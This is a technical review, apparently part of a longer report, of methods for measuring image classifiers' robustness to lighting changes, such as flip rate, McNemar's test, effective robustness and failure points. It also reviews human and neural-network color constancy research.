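The accuracy drop is a net figure. The classifier went from right to wrong on 120 objects and from wrong to right on 60, so the result changed for 180 objects, or 18 percent.

flip rate = pairs whose predicted label changes / all pairs

The flip rate here is at least 18 percent, because every answer that goes from right to wrong has changed. It may be higher, since the classifier may have switched from one wrong answer to another, such as from "bowl" to "vase", on some of the 140 objects it got wrong under both lights. If it did so on all 140, the flip rate would be 32 percent.

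In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) define instability as the share of images that a model gets right in at least one condition and wrong in another. They leave out cases where the answers differ but are all wrong, because it is hard to say which wrong answer is worse. They used five phones to photograph pictures on a screen and ran the same small network on all the photographs. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59 and 64 percent, but the network classified 14 to 17 percent of the images correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another. Instability can only grow as conditions are added, so a figure for five phones is not comparable with one for two lights.

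Scores of this kind need near-identical images. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022), a paper on object detectors, recommends consecutive video frames because popular datasets consist mostly of dissimilar pictures. Controlled pairs are also suitable, but separate daytime and night collections are not.

When a series has more than two images, the result also depends on which images the tester compares. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. For most types of change they compare each frame with the one before, but for added noise they compare each frame with the clean original. If the label switches from "mug" to "bowl" at the 16th of 31 frames and stays there, comparing each frame with the one before gives 1 flip in 30 comparisons, while comparing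 each with the original gives 16. For a lamp that dims in steps, comparing each photograph with the reference is usually better, because the user cares whether the label is still "mug". Hendrycks and Dietterich also use different terms from this report. They call the share of changed labels the flip probability, and their "flip rate" is that share divided by the share for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

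High accuracy alone keeps the number of changes low. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this when they compare two observers, such as a person and a network, on the same images. Their formula also works for one classifier under two lights:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means that both answers are right or both are wrong. In the example, the observed agreement is 0.82. If errors under B were independent of errors under A, the expected agreement would be 0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.644, so κ is about 0.49. A κ of 0 means that the classifier fails on unrelated sets of objects under the two lights. Here κ can be at most 0.83, because a 6-point drop in accuracy requires the answers for at least 60 objects to change between right and wrong. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the method works only when accuracy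 is neither perfect nor at chance level.

### Whether the drop could be luck

The 820 objects with the same outcome under both lights don't help to show which light is harder. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the 180 that changed. If both lights were equally hard, about half of these would be losses and half gains. With b for the losses and c for the gains, the statistic is

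(b − c)² / (b + c) = (120 − 60)² / 180 = 20

A value this high would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The 95 percent interval shows how large the drop could plausibly be. With n for the number of objects, it is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 6 ± 2.6 points

If the tester had photographed 1,000 objects under A and a different 1,000 under B, the interval would have been about ±3.7 points. The tester would need about 2,000 objects under each light to match the precision of the paired test.

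McNemar's test detects a difference in accuracy, not a lack of invariance. If 90 answers went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, the statistic would be 0, even though the answers had changed for 18 percent of the objects.

### The noise floor

Some of those label changes would have happened even if the lighting had stayed the same. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, moments apart, without touching the phone, and the network labeled one photo "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Before attributing any changes to the light, the tester has to measure the noise floor, which is the rate at which labels change between repeat shots under the same conditions.

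The way a photograph is saved can also change a classifier's answer. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs as JPEG files at three quality levels, accuracy stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 percent, but 7.6 percent of the photographs were classified correctly at one level and incorrectly at another. A tester should therefore use the same file format and settings throughout.

Repeat shots under both lights are necessary, because dim photographs are noisier. Suppose 5 percent of objects change between right and wrong when the tester repeats the shot under A, and 9 percent when the tester repeats it under B. Then

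excess changes = changes between A and B − average of the two repeat rates = 18 − 7 = 11 points

Each object has some chance of a right answer in a single shot, p under A and q under B. If the random errors in different shots are independent, subtracting the average leaves an excess equal to the mean of (p − q)² over all objects, which is zero only when the light changes no object's chance. The 11 points do not identify which objects the light affected, because that would take many repeats of each object.

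Models that answer questions in sentences add noise of their own. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, measured this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, score street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety and greenery. When the Street View car photographed an unchanged street again, the scores shifted by two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. Tan also kept the photograph fixed and changed only the file compression or the order of the questions. About half of the shift came from the scoring, and the rest depended on the photograph. Object labels may be much steadier than ratings of streets, so these figures may not apply to them. A tester of such a model should still measure two noise floors, one for repeated questions about the same file and one for repeated photographs of the same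 scene.

### Accuracy on each object's worst light

worst-light accuracy = objects right under every light / all objects = 680 / 1,000 = 68 percent

This score is 1 minus the worst-case loss for these two lights. It is lower than the accuracy under the harder light, 74 percent, because the model gets some objects wrong only under the easier one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar score for video. The model counts as right on a chosen frame only if it is also right on the ten frames before and the ten after.

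Random errors also lower this score. If 5 percent of answers change between repeat shots under A, the classifier would get only 77.5 percent of objects right in both shots, so the fair comparison for 68 percent is 77.5 percent, not 80. Adding lights or shots can only lower the score, so a fair comparison of two classifiers needs the same number of each.

### Mean corruption error

Some changes are harder than others, and a plain average over many kinds of change depends mostly on the hardest. To correct for this in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet. For one kind of damage, with E for the error rate and the sums running over the five strengths,

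corruption error = ΣE(network) / ΣE(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, usually given as a percentage. It compares a network's errors on damaged pictures with AlexNet's, and doesn't measure how much the damage increased the network's own error rate. ResNet-50, for example, scores 57 percent on the brightness edit. But it already makes only 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on unedited pictures, where their error rates are 23.9 and 43.5 percent. Most of its good brightness score therefore reflects its general accuracy.

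The relative version subtracts each network's error on clean pictures first:

relative corruption error = Σ[E(network) − clean error of network] / Σ[E(AlexNet) − clean error of AlexNet]

By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, and possibly a decline.

Suppose a reference model in the lamp test has an error rate of 30 percent under A and 40 percent under B. The classifier's corruption error is then 26/40, or 65 percent, and its relative corruption error is 6/10, or 60 percent. If the reference model's error rate had risen by only 1 point, the same classifier's relative score would be 600 percent. The relative score is therefore unreliable whenever the reference model's error rate barely changes between conditions.

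### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better under changed conditions too, so a researcher may want to know whether a training method adds anything beyond that. Taori and colleagues compare one model that falls from 80 to 75 percent with another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define

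effective robustness = accuracy in the changed condition − β(accuracy in the reference condition)

Here β(x) is the accuracy that ordinary models with reference accuracy x achieve in the changed condition. A straight line fitted to the results of 78 standard ImageNet models gives an estimate of β, after each accuracy p is transformed into logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a point is harder to gain. The fitted line is logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b, with slope w and intercept b.

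If a fit for the lamp test gave w = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 80 percent accuracy under A would be expected to reach 70.8 percent under B. The classifier reaches 74 percent, so its effective robustness is +3.2 points. For a model with 90 percent accuracy under A, the expected accuracy under B would be 84.5 percent. The expected drop shrinks from 9.2 to 5.5 points, so a 6-point drop would be better than expected for the weaker model but slightly worse than expected for the stronger one.

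A method can improve effective robustness while making a model less accurate. In one of their video tests, Taori and colleagues measured models trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. Effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

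In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised the more serious objection that the result can depend on which test set serves as the reference. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set made from YFCC. In each case, the models that hadn't trained on the reference data were less accurate on the reference test set, so they were expected to be less accurate in the changed condition.

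Their solution is to predict accuracy from both reference sets at once, with x and y for the two reference accuracies:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. On ObjectNet, the photographs of household objects in unusual rooms and poses, it fell from 4.2 to 1.8 points. An extra predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so it is better to test it on other models. For downloaded CLIP models not used in the fit, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 to 2.6 points.

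This is good evidence that much of CLIP's apparent advantage came from the choice of reference, though it doesn't affect CLIP's accuracy on the changed pictures. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Shi and colleagues also note that the straight-line relationship fails for some changes, so a tester would need dozens of models to check whether it holds for lighting. A warehouse choosing between two classifiers doesn't need this method, because it can compare their accuracy under its own lamps.

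### Curves and failure points

Testing at only two light levels doesn't show how accuracy changes between or beyond them. Suppose two classifiers are tested at 500, 200, 100, 50 and 20 lux. The first scores 90, 90, 88, 60 and 22 percent, and the second 74, 72, 70, 68 and 66. Both average 70 percent, but a plot of accuracy against light level shows that the first is much better down to 100 lux and much worse at 20.

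*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) draws such curves for more than 40 classifiers. Its images come from a generator with small add-ons that gradually strengthen one change, such as snow or a cartoon style, while keeping the layout roughly the same. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, 14 kinds of change and six strengths from 0 to 2.5. All the changes are to weather or style, so the method could be used to test lighting, but the paper reports no lighting results.

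For each picture, they also record where the classifier first fails:

failure point = smallest strength S at which f(X(S)) ≠ c

A failure point is the strength of an image change, such as added snow, at which a classifier stops giving the correct label. A histogram of failure points shows whether failures build up gradually or cluster around one strength. They built up gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style many occurred at a strength of about 1.5, perhaps because classifiers switched to the ImageNet class "comic book".

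The ranking of models can also change along the curve. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than its competitors at low strength and worse at high strength. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied when their one-sigma intervals overlap. The intervals of two equally good models with independent errors would fail to overlap about one time in six, so some of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance.

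The strength settings of simulated effects such as snow have no physical unit, so 2.0 is not twice as much snow as 1.0. Lighting is easier to score because a tester can give the failure point in lux. But random errors make the first failure come too early. If each photograph has a 2 percent chance of a random error, 11 percent of objects will fail at least once across six light levels by chance alone. Taking three photographs at each level and counting a failure only when at least two are misclassified reduces this to less than 1 percent. A classifier may also get an object right again after its first failure, so the tester should keep the results at every level for each object.

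### When two factors interact

A tester who varies the lamp and the backdrop separately may miss failures that occur only when both change. Suppose accuracy against a kitchen backdrop is 90 percent in bright light and 84 percent in dim light, while against a lawn it is 80 and 60 percent. Dimming the light lowers accuracy by 6 points in the kitchen and 20 on the lawn. The interaction is the difference between those drops, 14 points, and measuring it requires testing all four combinations. Baek and colleagues found this kind of interaction between room light and camera settings, with the lamps affecting accuracy far more at some manual settings than under automatic exposure.

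The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. If dimming halves the odds of a right answer, accuracy falls from 98 to about 96 percent on one backdrop and from 80 to about 67 percent on another. The second drop is more than six times as large in percentage points, but the two are equal on the logit scale. A user who counts mistakes should use percentage points, while a researcher who wants to know whether the backdrop makes the classifier more sensitive to light should look at both scales.

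### Confidence

To measure calibration, the tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, for example 70 to 80 percent, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

This calculation must be done separately for each light. If the classifier in the example reports an average confidence of 75 percent under A and 79 percent under B, it is underconfident by 5 points in bright light and overconfident by 5 points in dim light. Over all the photographs, average confidence and average accuracy are both 77 percent because the two errors cancel.

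Low confidence can be a sign that an answer will flip, but not a reliable one. Among the images that Cidon and colleagues found unstable, right and wrong answers had nearly the same confidence, which was usually low. But for a noticeable group, the network's confidence was very high on one phone and low on another. Confidence also can't be used to compare the stability of different models, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 means different things if the models are calibrated differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided it for that reason.

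Newer methods for flagging unfamiliar pictures are not necessarily better than using the classifier's confidence in its top label. Baek and colleagues compared five methods on 54 combinations of light and camera settings. Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well, but ViM, one of the newest methods, accepted many photographs as familiar even at settings where accuracy was close to zero.

### Counting objects, not photographs

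Three shots of the same mug under the same lamp provide little more evidence than one. If a test has 50 objects with three shots each, and the correlation between shots of an object is 0.9, the 150 photographs provide about as much evidence as 54 independent ones. Treating them as 150 independent photographs would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

Resampling by object, a form of the statistical bootstrap, avoids this. The tester draws 50 objects at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all the photographs of each object drawn. The tester repeats this several thousand times and uses the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. This works for any of the scores above. If the claim covers new classes as well as new objects, the tester should resample classes too.

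With 50 objects and the same proportions as in the example, the interval on the 6-point drop would be about ±12 points. A test this small can reveal a severe failure, but it can't confirm that a drop stays below 2 or 3 points.

Photographs can share errors for other reasons. Tan computes standard errors from the averages for each place, but finds that streets photographed in the same city and month still share part of their error. Averaging over a district doesn't remove it. The same thing happens in a laboratory if the tester takes all the photographs under light A on Monday and all those under light B on Tuesday, and someone bumps the lens in between. Randomizing the order of the lights for each object prevents this.

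### Similarity of internal representations

To compare two representations, a tester can use the same cosine that Bersch and colleagues used for class weights:

similarity = [r(A) · r(B)] / [|r(A)| |r(B)|]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the representations of the same object under the two lights. Dünkel and colleagues use this score to check whether a strongly altered picture still resembles the original. A value such as 0.91 is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with.

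The similarity between repeat photographs of an object serves as the upper reference for the score, and the similarity between objects of different classes serves as the lower one. In a study of mouse visual cortex, *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) averages similarity over all combinations of repeated presentations, leaving out comparisons of a trial with itself, which would always give 1. A tester can do the same with repeat photographs. If repeat photographs of a mug have a similarity of 0.98, mugs and bowls 0.70, and the same mug under A and B 0.91, the score for the change from A to B is three-quarters of the way from the lower reference to the upper one.

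### Common misreadings

An average over many conditions can look acceptable even when the classifier almost always fails in some of them. In Baek and colleagues' test with photographs of a monitor, ResNet-50 averaged about 50 percent over all manual settings. With the lamps on, it scored 79.0 percent at the best settings and 4.5 percent at the worst. Because scores can vary this widely between conditions, the tester should report the lowest score next to the average.

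A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that good and mediocre classifiers score almost the same. In CNS-Bench, none of the models Dünkel and colleagues list lost more than about 2 points at a strength of 1, but at 2.5 they lost about 5 to 19. If every model shows the same tiny drop, the tester should extend the range of strengths until some models clearly fail, but not so far that people can no longer recognize the objects.

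A weak model can look invariant because it has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that labels 5 percent of objects correctly under A and 4 percent under B loses 1 point, and at most 9 percent of its answers can change between right and wrong. The main sign of this problem is low accuracy in the reference condition. The flip rate may also be far higher than the share of objects that change between right and wrong, or close to zero if the model gives almost every object the same label.

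A representation can change a lot without changing the label. Suppose it consists of two numbers and goes from (3, 0) to (3, 4) when the lamp dims. The cosine similarity is only 0.6, but if the last layer uses just the first number, no score changes. A small change in the representation can also change the label. If the two numbers are themselves the scores for "mug" and "bowl", a move from (1.00, 0.98) to (0.98, 1.00) changes the label even though the similarity stays above 0.999. The tester should therefore also compare the gap between the top two scores, which determines how close the label is to changing.

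## How vision science measures constancy under changing light

Scores such as the accuracy drop and the flip rate record only whether an answer is right or whether it changed. For more than a century, vision scientists have studied a matter of degree: how far the color a person sees shifts when the light on a surface changes. If a gray mug looks slightly orange under a warm bulb, the viewer has compensated for part of the bulb's color, and the experimenter tries to measure how much. Other experiments test whether people still recognize an object or a face after the light changes, which is closer to a classifier's job.

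### Four tasks for measuring perceived color

An experimenter can't observe the color a person sees and has to infer it from what the person does. *Color Constancy and Contextual Effects on Color Appearance* (Olkkonen and Ekroll, 2016) reviews the usual tasks and their weaknesses.

In asymmetric matching, the participant sees two patches, each in surroundings lit by a different light. For example, a gray mug might stand under a warm bulb on the left half of a screen, and a mug of adjustable color in neutral light on the right. The participant adjusts the right mug until it matches the left one. Someone with perfect constancy would make it gray, while someone with no constancy would make it orange, because an orange mug in neutral light sends the same light to the eye as a gray mug under the bulb. Some participants complain that no setting looks quite right. With two lights in view, participants'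 eyes can't fully adapt to either.

In achromatic adjustment, the participant adjusts a single patch until it looks gray under one light, then does the same under another. This method needs no comparison patch, but it tests only gray, and Olkkonen and Ekroll warn against assuming that other colors behave the same way.

In color naming, the participant says "green" or "brown" for each sample. These names are as coarse as a classifier's labels, so a sample's color can shift visibly without changing its name. The tester therefore needs to know how many names would change if the participant had no constancy. *Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024) cites measurements that put this at 40 to 50 percent for a standard set of color samples. If 45 names out of 100 would change without constancy and only 9 do, the participant has avoided 80 percent of the possible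 changes.

In a selection task, the participant sees an object under one light and picks the matching one from several under another light. One version shows computer-rendered cubes whose left and right sides are under different lights, and the participant finds the button on one side that matches a button on the other. People did this very well with complex three-dimensional scenes but poorly with simple flat ones.

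In another set of experiments, participants saw four real objects under two lights and had to find the odd one out. Their choices fitted a strategy of comparing how similar the colors looked, which is simpler than working out each object's reflectance. Passing a selection test therefore doesn't prove that a person or a classifier has worked out reflectance.

### The constancy index and the Brunswik ratio

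Researchers quantify a match by plotting colors in a space where distance roughly corresponds to how different two colors look. CIELAB is a common choice, and its unit of distance is ΔE. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) gives about 2.3 units as the smallest difference people usually notice.

The calculation uses three points: the perfect match, which has the same surface color as the target; the zero-constancy match, which sends the same light to the eye as the target; and the match the participant actually made. With a for the distance from the zero-constancy match to the perfect one, and b for the distance from the participant's match to the perfect one,

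constancy index = 1 − b/a

Suppose the perfect match is at (0, 0), the zero-constancy match at (20, 0) and the participant's match at (5, 3). Then a is 20, b is √(5² + 3²) = 5.83, and the index is 0.71.

The Brunswik ratio counts only progress along the line from the zero-constancy match to the perfect one:

Brunswik ratio = distance covered along that line / a = 15/20 = 0.75

The two scores differ because the participant's match is 3 units to one side of the line. Incomplete compensation for the light would leave the match on the line, so the sideways error probably has another cause, such as an unsteady setting or an imperfect memory. This error lowers the constancy index but doesn't affect the Brunswik ratio.

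The Brunswik ratio can be a perfect 1 even when the match is wrong. A match at (0, 15) has a ratio of 1 although it is 15 units from the right color, and its constancy index is only 0.25. The ratio can also exceed 1. A participant who overcompensates and makes a match at (−5, 0) has a ratio of 1.25 and an index of 0.75.

The constancy index has the opposite weakness, because it treats random error as a lack of constancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated an observer with perfect constancy whose matches varied randomly by about 5 units. The Brunswik ratio averaged close to 100 percent, but the constancy index averaged about 80 percent. Averaging the matches before calculating the index removes some of this error. In one earlier study, averaging over many observers raised the index from 60 to 70 percent.

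Researchers disagree about which score is more misleading. *The rosy-fingered dawn* gives the example of a participant who matched five colors under simulated skylight and scored 78 percent on the constancy index but 95 percent on the Brunswik ratio. Reeves calls the second figure a gross exaggeration because four of the five matches fell well short. A sensible report gives both scores and the distance b, so that readers can see how large the errors were.

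Both scores also depend on the size of the change in light. An error of 5 units along the line gives an index of 0.75 if the light shifts the color by 20 units, but only 0.50 if the shift is 10. Indexes from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. *Levels of color constancy from some experimental studies*, a table of published results, lists the task, the lights, the apparatus and the available cues beside each score, a practice worth copying.

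### Matching the appearance or matching the paper

The wording of the instructions can change measured constancy even when the picture stays the same. In 1986, Arend and Reeves simulated two displays of flat, matte surfaces under different lights on a monitor and had participants match patches between them. According to the instructions Cohen quotes, participants had to either match the hue and saturation of the patch or make it look as if it were "cut from the same piece of paper". Gegenfurtner and colleagues report that constancy was quite low when participants matched hue and saturation and higher when they matched the paper.

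A person can correctly say both that a surface looks different under a new light and that the surface itself is the same. Olkkonen and Ekroll point out that a sheet of white paper often looks yellower in sunlight than in shade, but nobody thinks the paper has changed. Some researchers therefore test only whether people can tell a change of light from a change of surface. People are good at this, even when their color matches suggest that the colors look different to them.

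A tester who questions a vision-language model must also choose whether to ask about appearance ("What color does the mug look in this photo?") or about the surface ("What color is the mug itself?"). For a gray mug under orange light, "orange" and "gray" can both be correct, the first as an answer about appearance and the second as an answer about the surface. If the wording is vague or changes between lights, the tester can't tell whether a changed answer reflects poor constancy or a different reading of the question.

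### Familiar objects in an ordinary room

Laboratory estimates of color constancy range from about 15 to 80 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with daily life, where people rarely disagree about the color of a shirt. Gegenfurtner and colleagues thought this mismatch was partly due to the laboratory tasks, especially those using small, flat patches on a monitor, so they designed a task closer to everyday use.

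Sixteen members of a university psychology department brought in 17 objects whose colors they knew well, including a green scarf, a red candle and a wooden chess piece. The experimenter kept the objects out of sight until the study was over. Over several weeks, the participants chose colors in furnished rooms under five kinds of light: plain daylight, and daylight that window filters made greenish, yellowish, reddish or purplish.

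In each session, the participant first spent at least two minutes sorting bins of color samples by hue, which gave the eyes time to adapt. The samples were 1,600 Munsell chips, arranged by hue, lightness and colorfulness in steps that look roughly equal. The participant then picked the chip that best matched the absent object. The researchers treated the chip chosen in plain daylight as the correct one, so remembering the scarf as greener than it was didn't lower a participant's score, as long as the memory stayed the same from session to session.

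Participants chose the same chip under colored light as in daylight, or one right next to it, in 90 percent of cases. Chance would produce this less than 2 percent of the time. The average Brunswik ratio was 93.9 percent and the median 99.2 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often participants chose exactly the same chip, with 50 percent in one place and 23 of 132 cases, or 17 percent, in another.

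How close to perfect this is depends partly on how it is scored. The average error was 5.5 units, and the filters shifted the colors by about 24 units on average, giving a constancy index of roughly 0.77. By this measure the result looks much less exceptional, since Reeves cites an average of 74 percent for 60 earlier studies.

The better argument for near-perfect constancy is based on the limits of memory. In an earlier study with the same objects, the researchers had found that people's long-term memory for the colors was accurate only to within about one chip, or roughly 5 units. Most of the average 5.5-unit error could therefore have occurred without any change in light. Measuring a classifier's noise floor before attributing its errors to lighting follows the same reasoning. Constancy still clearly failed in some cases, such as the red candle, whose color its owner missed by 24 units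 in reddish light.

Sorting the chips by hue may also have helped. The researchers moved the bins between sessions so that participants couldn't return to the same spot, but the bins were still in hue order. Participants could have looked for the scarf's color partway between the yellowest and bluest greens. Comparing a color with its neighbors is a legitimate way to achieve constancy, but few ordinary rooms contain 1,600 color samples to compare.

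Gegenfurtner and colleagues also checked a known obstacle to constancy, surfaces that look identical in one light but different in another. They searched a collection of 11,302 measured surfaces for any that would match a chosen chip under one of their five lights but not under another. Such surfaces seem to have been rare with these objects and lights. There were about six per object on average, and none for eight of the 17 objects. The number of such surfaces also didn't predict how well people did.

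### When the light comes from the other side

Someone can misjudge the color of a mug and still recognize it as a mug, so researchers need to test recognition separately from color perception. Many recognition tests change the direction of the light.

A common measure in these experiments is sensitivity, usually written d′. Suppose a participant sees two objects one after the other and has to say whether they are the same. A hit is the answer "same" when they are, and a false alarm is the answer "same" when they aren't. Then

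d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A participant who answers "same" every time has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, so the responses show no sensitivity. The measure therefore tests both invariance and sensitivity.

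In *Why the visual recognition system might encode the effects of illumination*, Tarr, Kersten and Bülthoff (1998) rendered three-dimensional objects with light from the left or the right. Participants judged whether two objects were the same regardless of the light. With six objects that were easy to tell apart, changing the light direction slowed people down but did not reduce their sensitivity. Accuracy alone would not have shown the effect. Many classifiers take the same time over every image, so a tester looking for a similar effect would have to measure something else, such as the gap between the classifier's two highest scores.

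The researchers then added six objects that closely resembled the first six. When the objects cast normal dark shadows, changing the light direction now made people slower and less accurate. With white shadows, the change reduced sensitivity much more. With no shadows, the change did not impair performance, but people did worse overall.

Removing shadows didn't help, which suggests they are more than clutter. Tarr and colleagues conclude that people use shadows to work out an object's three-dimensional shape and also remember the effects of the light. The results with white shadows support this, because these shadows had edges in the same places as normal ones but didn't look like the result of any real light.

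The effect also appeared in a third experiment, where participants named objects instead of comparing two pictures. They practiced with six objects, shown from several views but lit from one side. They were slower and less accurate when the light came from an unfamiliar side, whether or not they had practiced with that view of the object.

### Shadows on vegetables and on faces

Shadows made almost no difference to how accurately or quickly people named familiar food. Braje, Legge and Kersten (2000), in *Invariant recognition of natural objects in the presence of shadows*, photographed fruits and vegetables with a flash either close to the lens, which left almost no visible shadows, or 45 degrees to one side. Twenty-four students named 20 kinds of food from a list they had seen beforehand. They were right 83 percent of the time with shadows and 82 percent without, and their typical response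 times were 1,037 and 1,051 milliseconds.

The shadows were noticeable, since another group of viewers could tell which of two photographs had more of them 96 percent of the time. To make shadows harder to discount, the researchers removed the color, because a surface usually keeps its hue across a shadow's edge, and blurred the pictures, because viewers can often identify a shadow by its soft edge. Both changes made the food harder to name, but shadows still had no overall effect. Shadows also made no difference when another group saw each picture for only 30 milliseconds.

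Shadows had an effect only when the researchers reduced the photographs to pure black and white, so that a shadow looked the same as a dark surface. In the first half of that experiment, accuracy was 63 percent with shadows and 71 percent without. In the second half, the difference was no longer significant. Participants may have learned how the shadows looked or become familiar with the foods. In the other experiments, each participant also saw every condition over hundreds of trials, so averaging could have hidden a brief early effect.

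The average also obscured differences between foods. Shadows slowed the naming of red lettuce and red potatoes by more than 700 milliseconds but sped up the naming of lemon slices, probably because the shadow put a darker background behind the pale slices.

Faces gave a different result in earlier experiments by Braje and other colleagues. People were worse at deciding whether two pictures showed the same person when the light direction changed or when the faces had cast shadows. When people learned to name eight faces, a new light direction again made them worse, but adding or removing cast shadows did not.

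Braje and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. A banana's outline and color are enough to distinguish it from an apple, and a shadow changes neither very much. Two faces share the same general shape, so telling them apart depends on small details that a shadow can hide or be mistaken for. Tarr and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell only after they added similar objects. The studies also differed in design. The food study compared pictures with and without shadows, while the face and novel-object studies changed the light between one picture and the next. The food results therefore don't show that people could tell two varieties of apple apart just as well after the light changed.

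A tester can check for the same pattern in a classifier by testing it under the same lights on broad classes, such as "mug" and "bicycle", and on similar ones, such as 6 mm and 8 mm bolts. A good result on the broad classes is only weak evidence that the classifier will do well on the bolts.

### Dim light or changed light

A classifier may do worse in dim light because the pictures contain too little information or because they differ from the ones it learned from. Lim, Lee and Or (2022), in *Incongruence in Lighting Impairs Face Identification*, separated these explanations for people by testing every combination of learning light and test light. Twenty-four participants studied 16 faces, all photographed in either bright or dim light, then tried to pick them out from among 16 new ones, with all the test photographs in either bright or dim light. Each participant completed all four combinations,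 with a new set of faces for each.

| Light when learning | Light when tested | Studied faces recognized | New faces wrongly "recognized" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 77.6% | 25.0% |
| Dim | Dim | 75.0% | 21.6% |
| Dim | Bright | 62.5% | 22.7% |
| Bright | Dim | 56.0% | 26.6% |

People who learned and were tested in dim light did about as well as they did when both took place in bright light. Changing from one light level to the other between learning and testing lowered recognition by 12 to 22 points. False alarms hardly changed, so participants weren't just guessing more.

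Some of this drop in performance may come from the photographs, because the researchers had only one picture of each man in each light. Participants saw the same photograph they had studied, changed only in size, when the light stayed the same. When the light changed, they saw a different photograph, which may also have differed slightly in pose or expression. With a second photograph of each man in the same light, the researchers could have measured how much this mattered.

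The four-way design works for classifiers too. A tester can train one copy of a network on bright pictures and another on dim ones, then test both copies on both kinds. If the copy trained on dim pictures does well on dim pictures, those pictures contain enough information to classify them, and adding dim examples to the training set may fix the problem. If both copies fail on dim pictures, better lamps or a better camera may be the only remedy.

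### Giving networks a color constancy test

Flachot and colleagues gave neural networks a task similar to choosing a Munsell chip. They rendered a simple room with six colored patches on its back wall and an object floating in front of them. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface colors. Each color appeared once under each of 279 natural lights, which made 446,400 images. The networks had to identify the object's surface color, whatever its shape. They received the simulated responses of the three types of color-sensitive cells in the human eye instead of red, green and blue values.

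The main network, DeepCC, was small, with three convolutional layers and two further layers before the output. The researchers trained ten copies from different random starting points. They also trained a control network of the same design on images all lit by the same standard daylight.

The main test used 330 of the colors and four lights absent from the networks' training, each 10 units from neutral. Two of the lights, one yellowish and one bluish, lay along the range of natural daylight. The other two, one greenish and one reddish, lay at right angles to it. DeepCC chose exactly the right color in most cases, and its constancy index was above 0.83 for three-quarters of the images. The control network almost never chose the right color. The network's design therefore did not produce constancy without training under varied light.

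DeepCC also did better than a standard correction for the color of the light. That correction applied the diagonal model to the whole image using the lamp's true color, but its median index was only 0.65. Light bouncing between the walls and the object makes the illumination vary within the room, so one set of three factors can't be right everywhere.

Flachot and colleagues call DeepCC's performance better than human because its index of 0.83 is near the top of the range in experiments with people. The comparison is weak because DeepCC had trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures of the same room, and the change of light was small. Neighboring chips are typically 7.3 units apart, so choosing the chip next to the right one after a 10-unit shift gives an index of about 0.27. In Gegenfurtner and colleagues' rooms, where the average shift was about 24 units, the same error would give about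 0.70.

### Removing and contradicting the cues

To find out how the networks estimated the lighting, Flachot and colleagues altered the room without retraining the networks. They removed the six patches or showed them as they would look in neutral light. In the most drastic change, they cut out the object, still lit by its original colored light, and put it in a room lit entirely by neutral light. The table gives median results for DeepCC and for a much larger ResNet-50 that they trained on the same color task.

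| Scene | DeepCC accuracy | DeepCC index | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| No patches | 40% | 0.6 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Patches in the wrong light | 25% | 0.23 | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| Whole background in the wrong light | 0% | −0.46 | 0% | −0.32 |

DeepCC relied heavily on the patches, and misleading patches reduced its performance more than missing ones. ResNet-50 must have relied mostly on cues elsewhere in the room. Both networks failed when the whole background indicated the wrong light. Their constancy indices fell below zero because their errors were larger than the shift the light caused.

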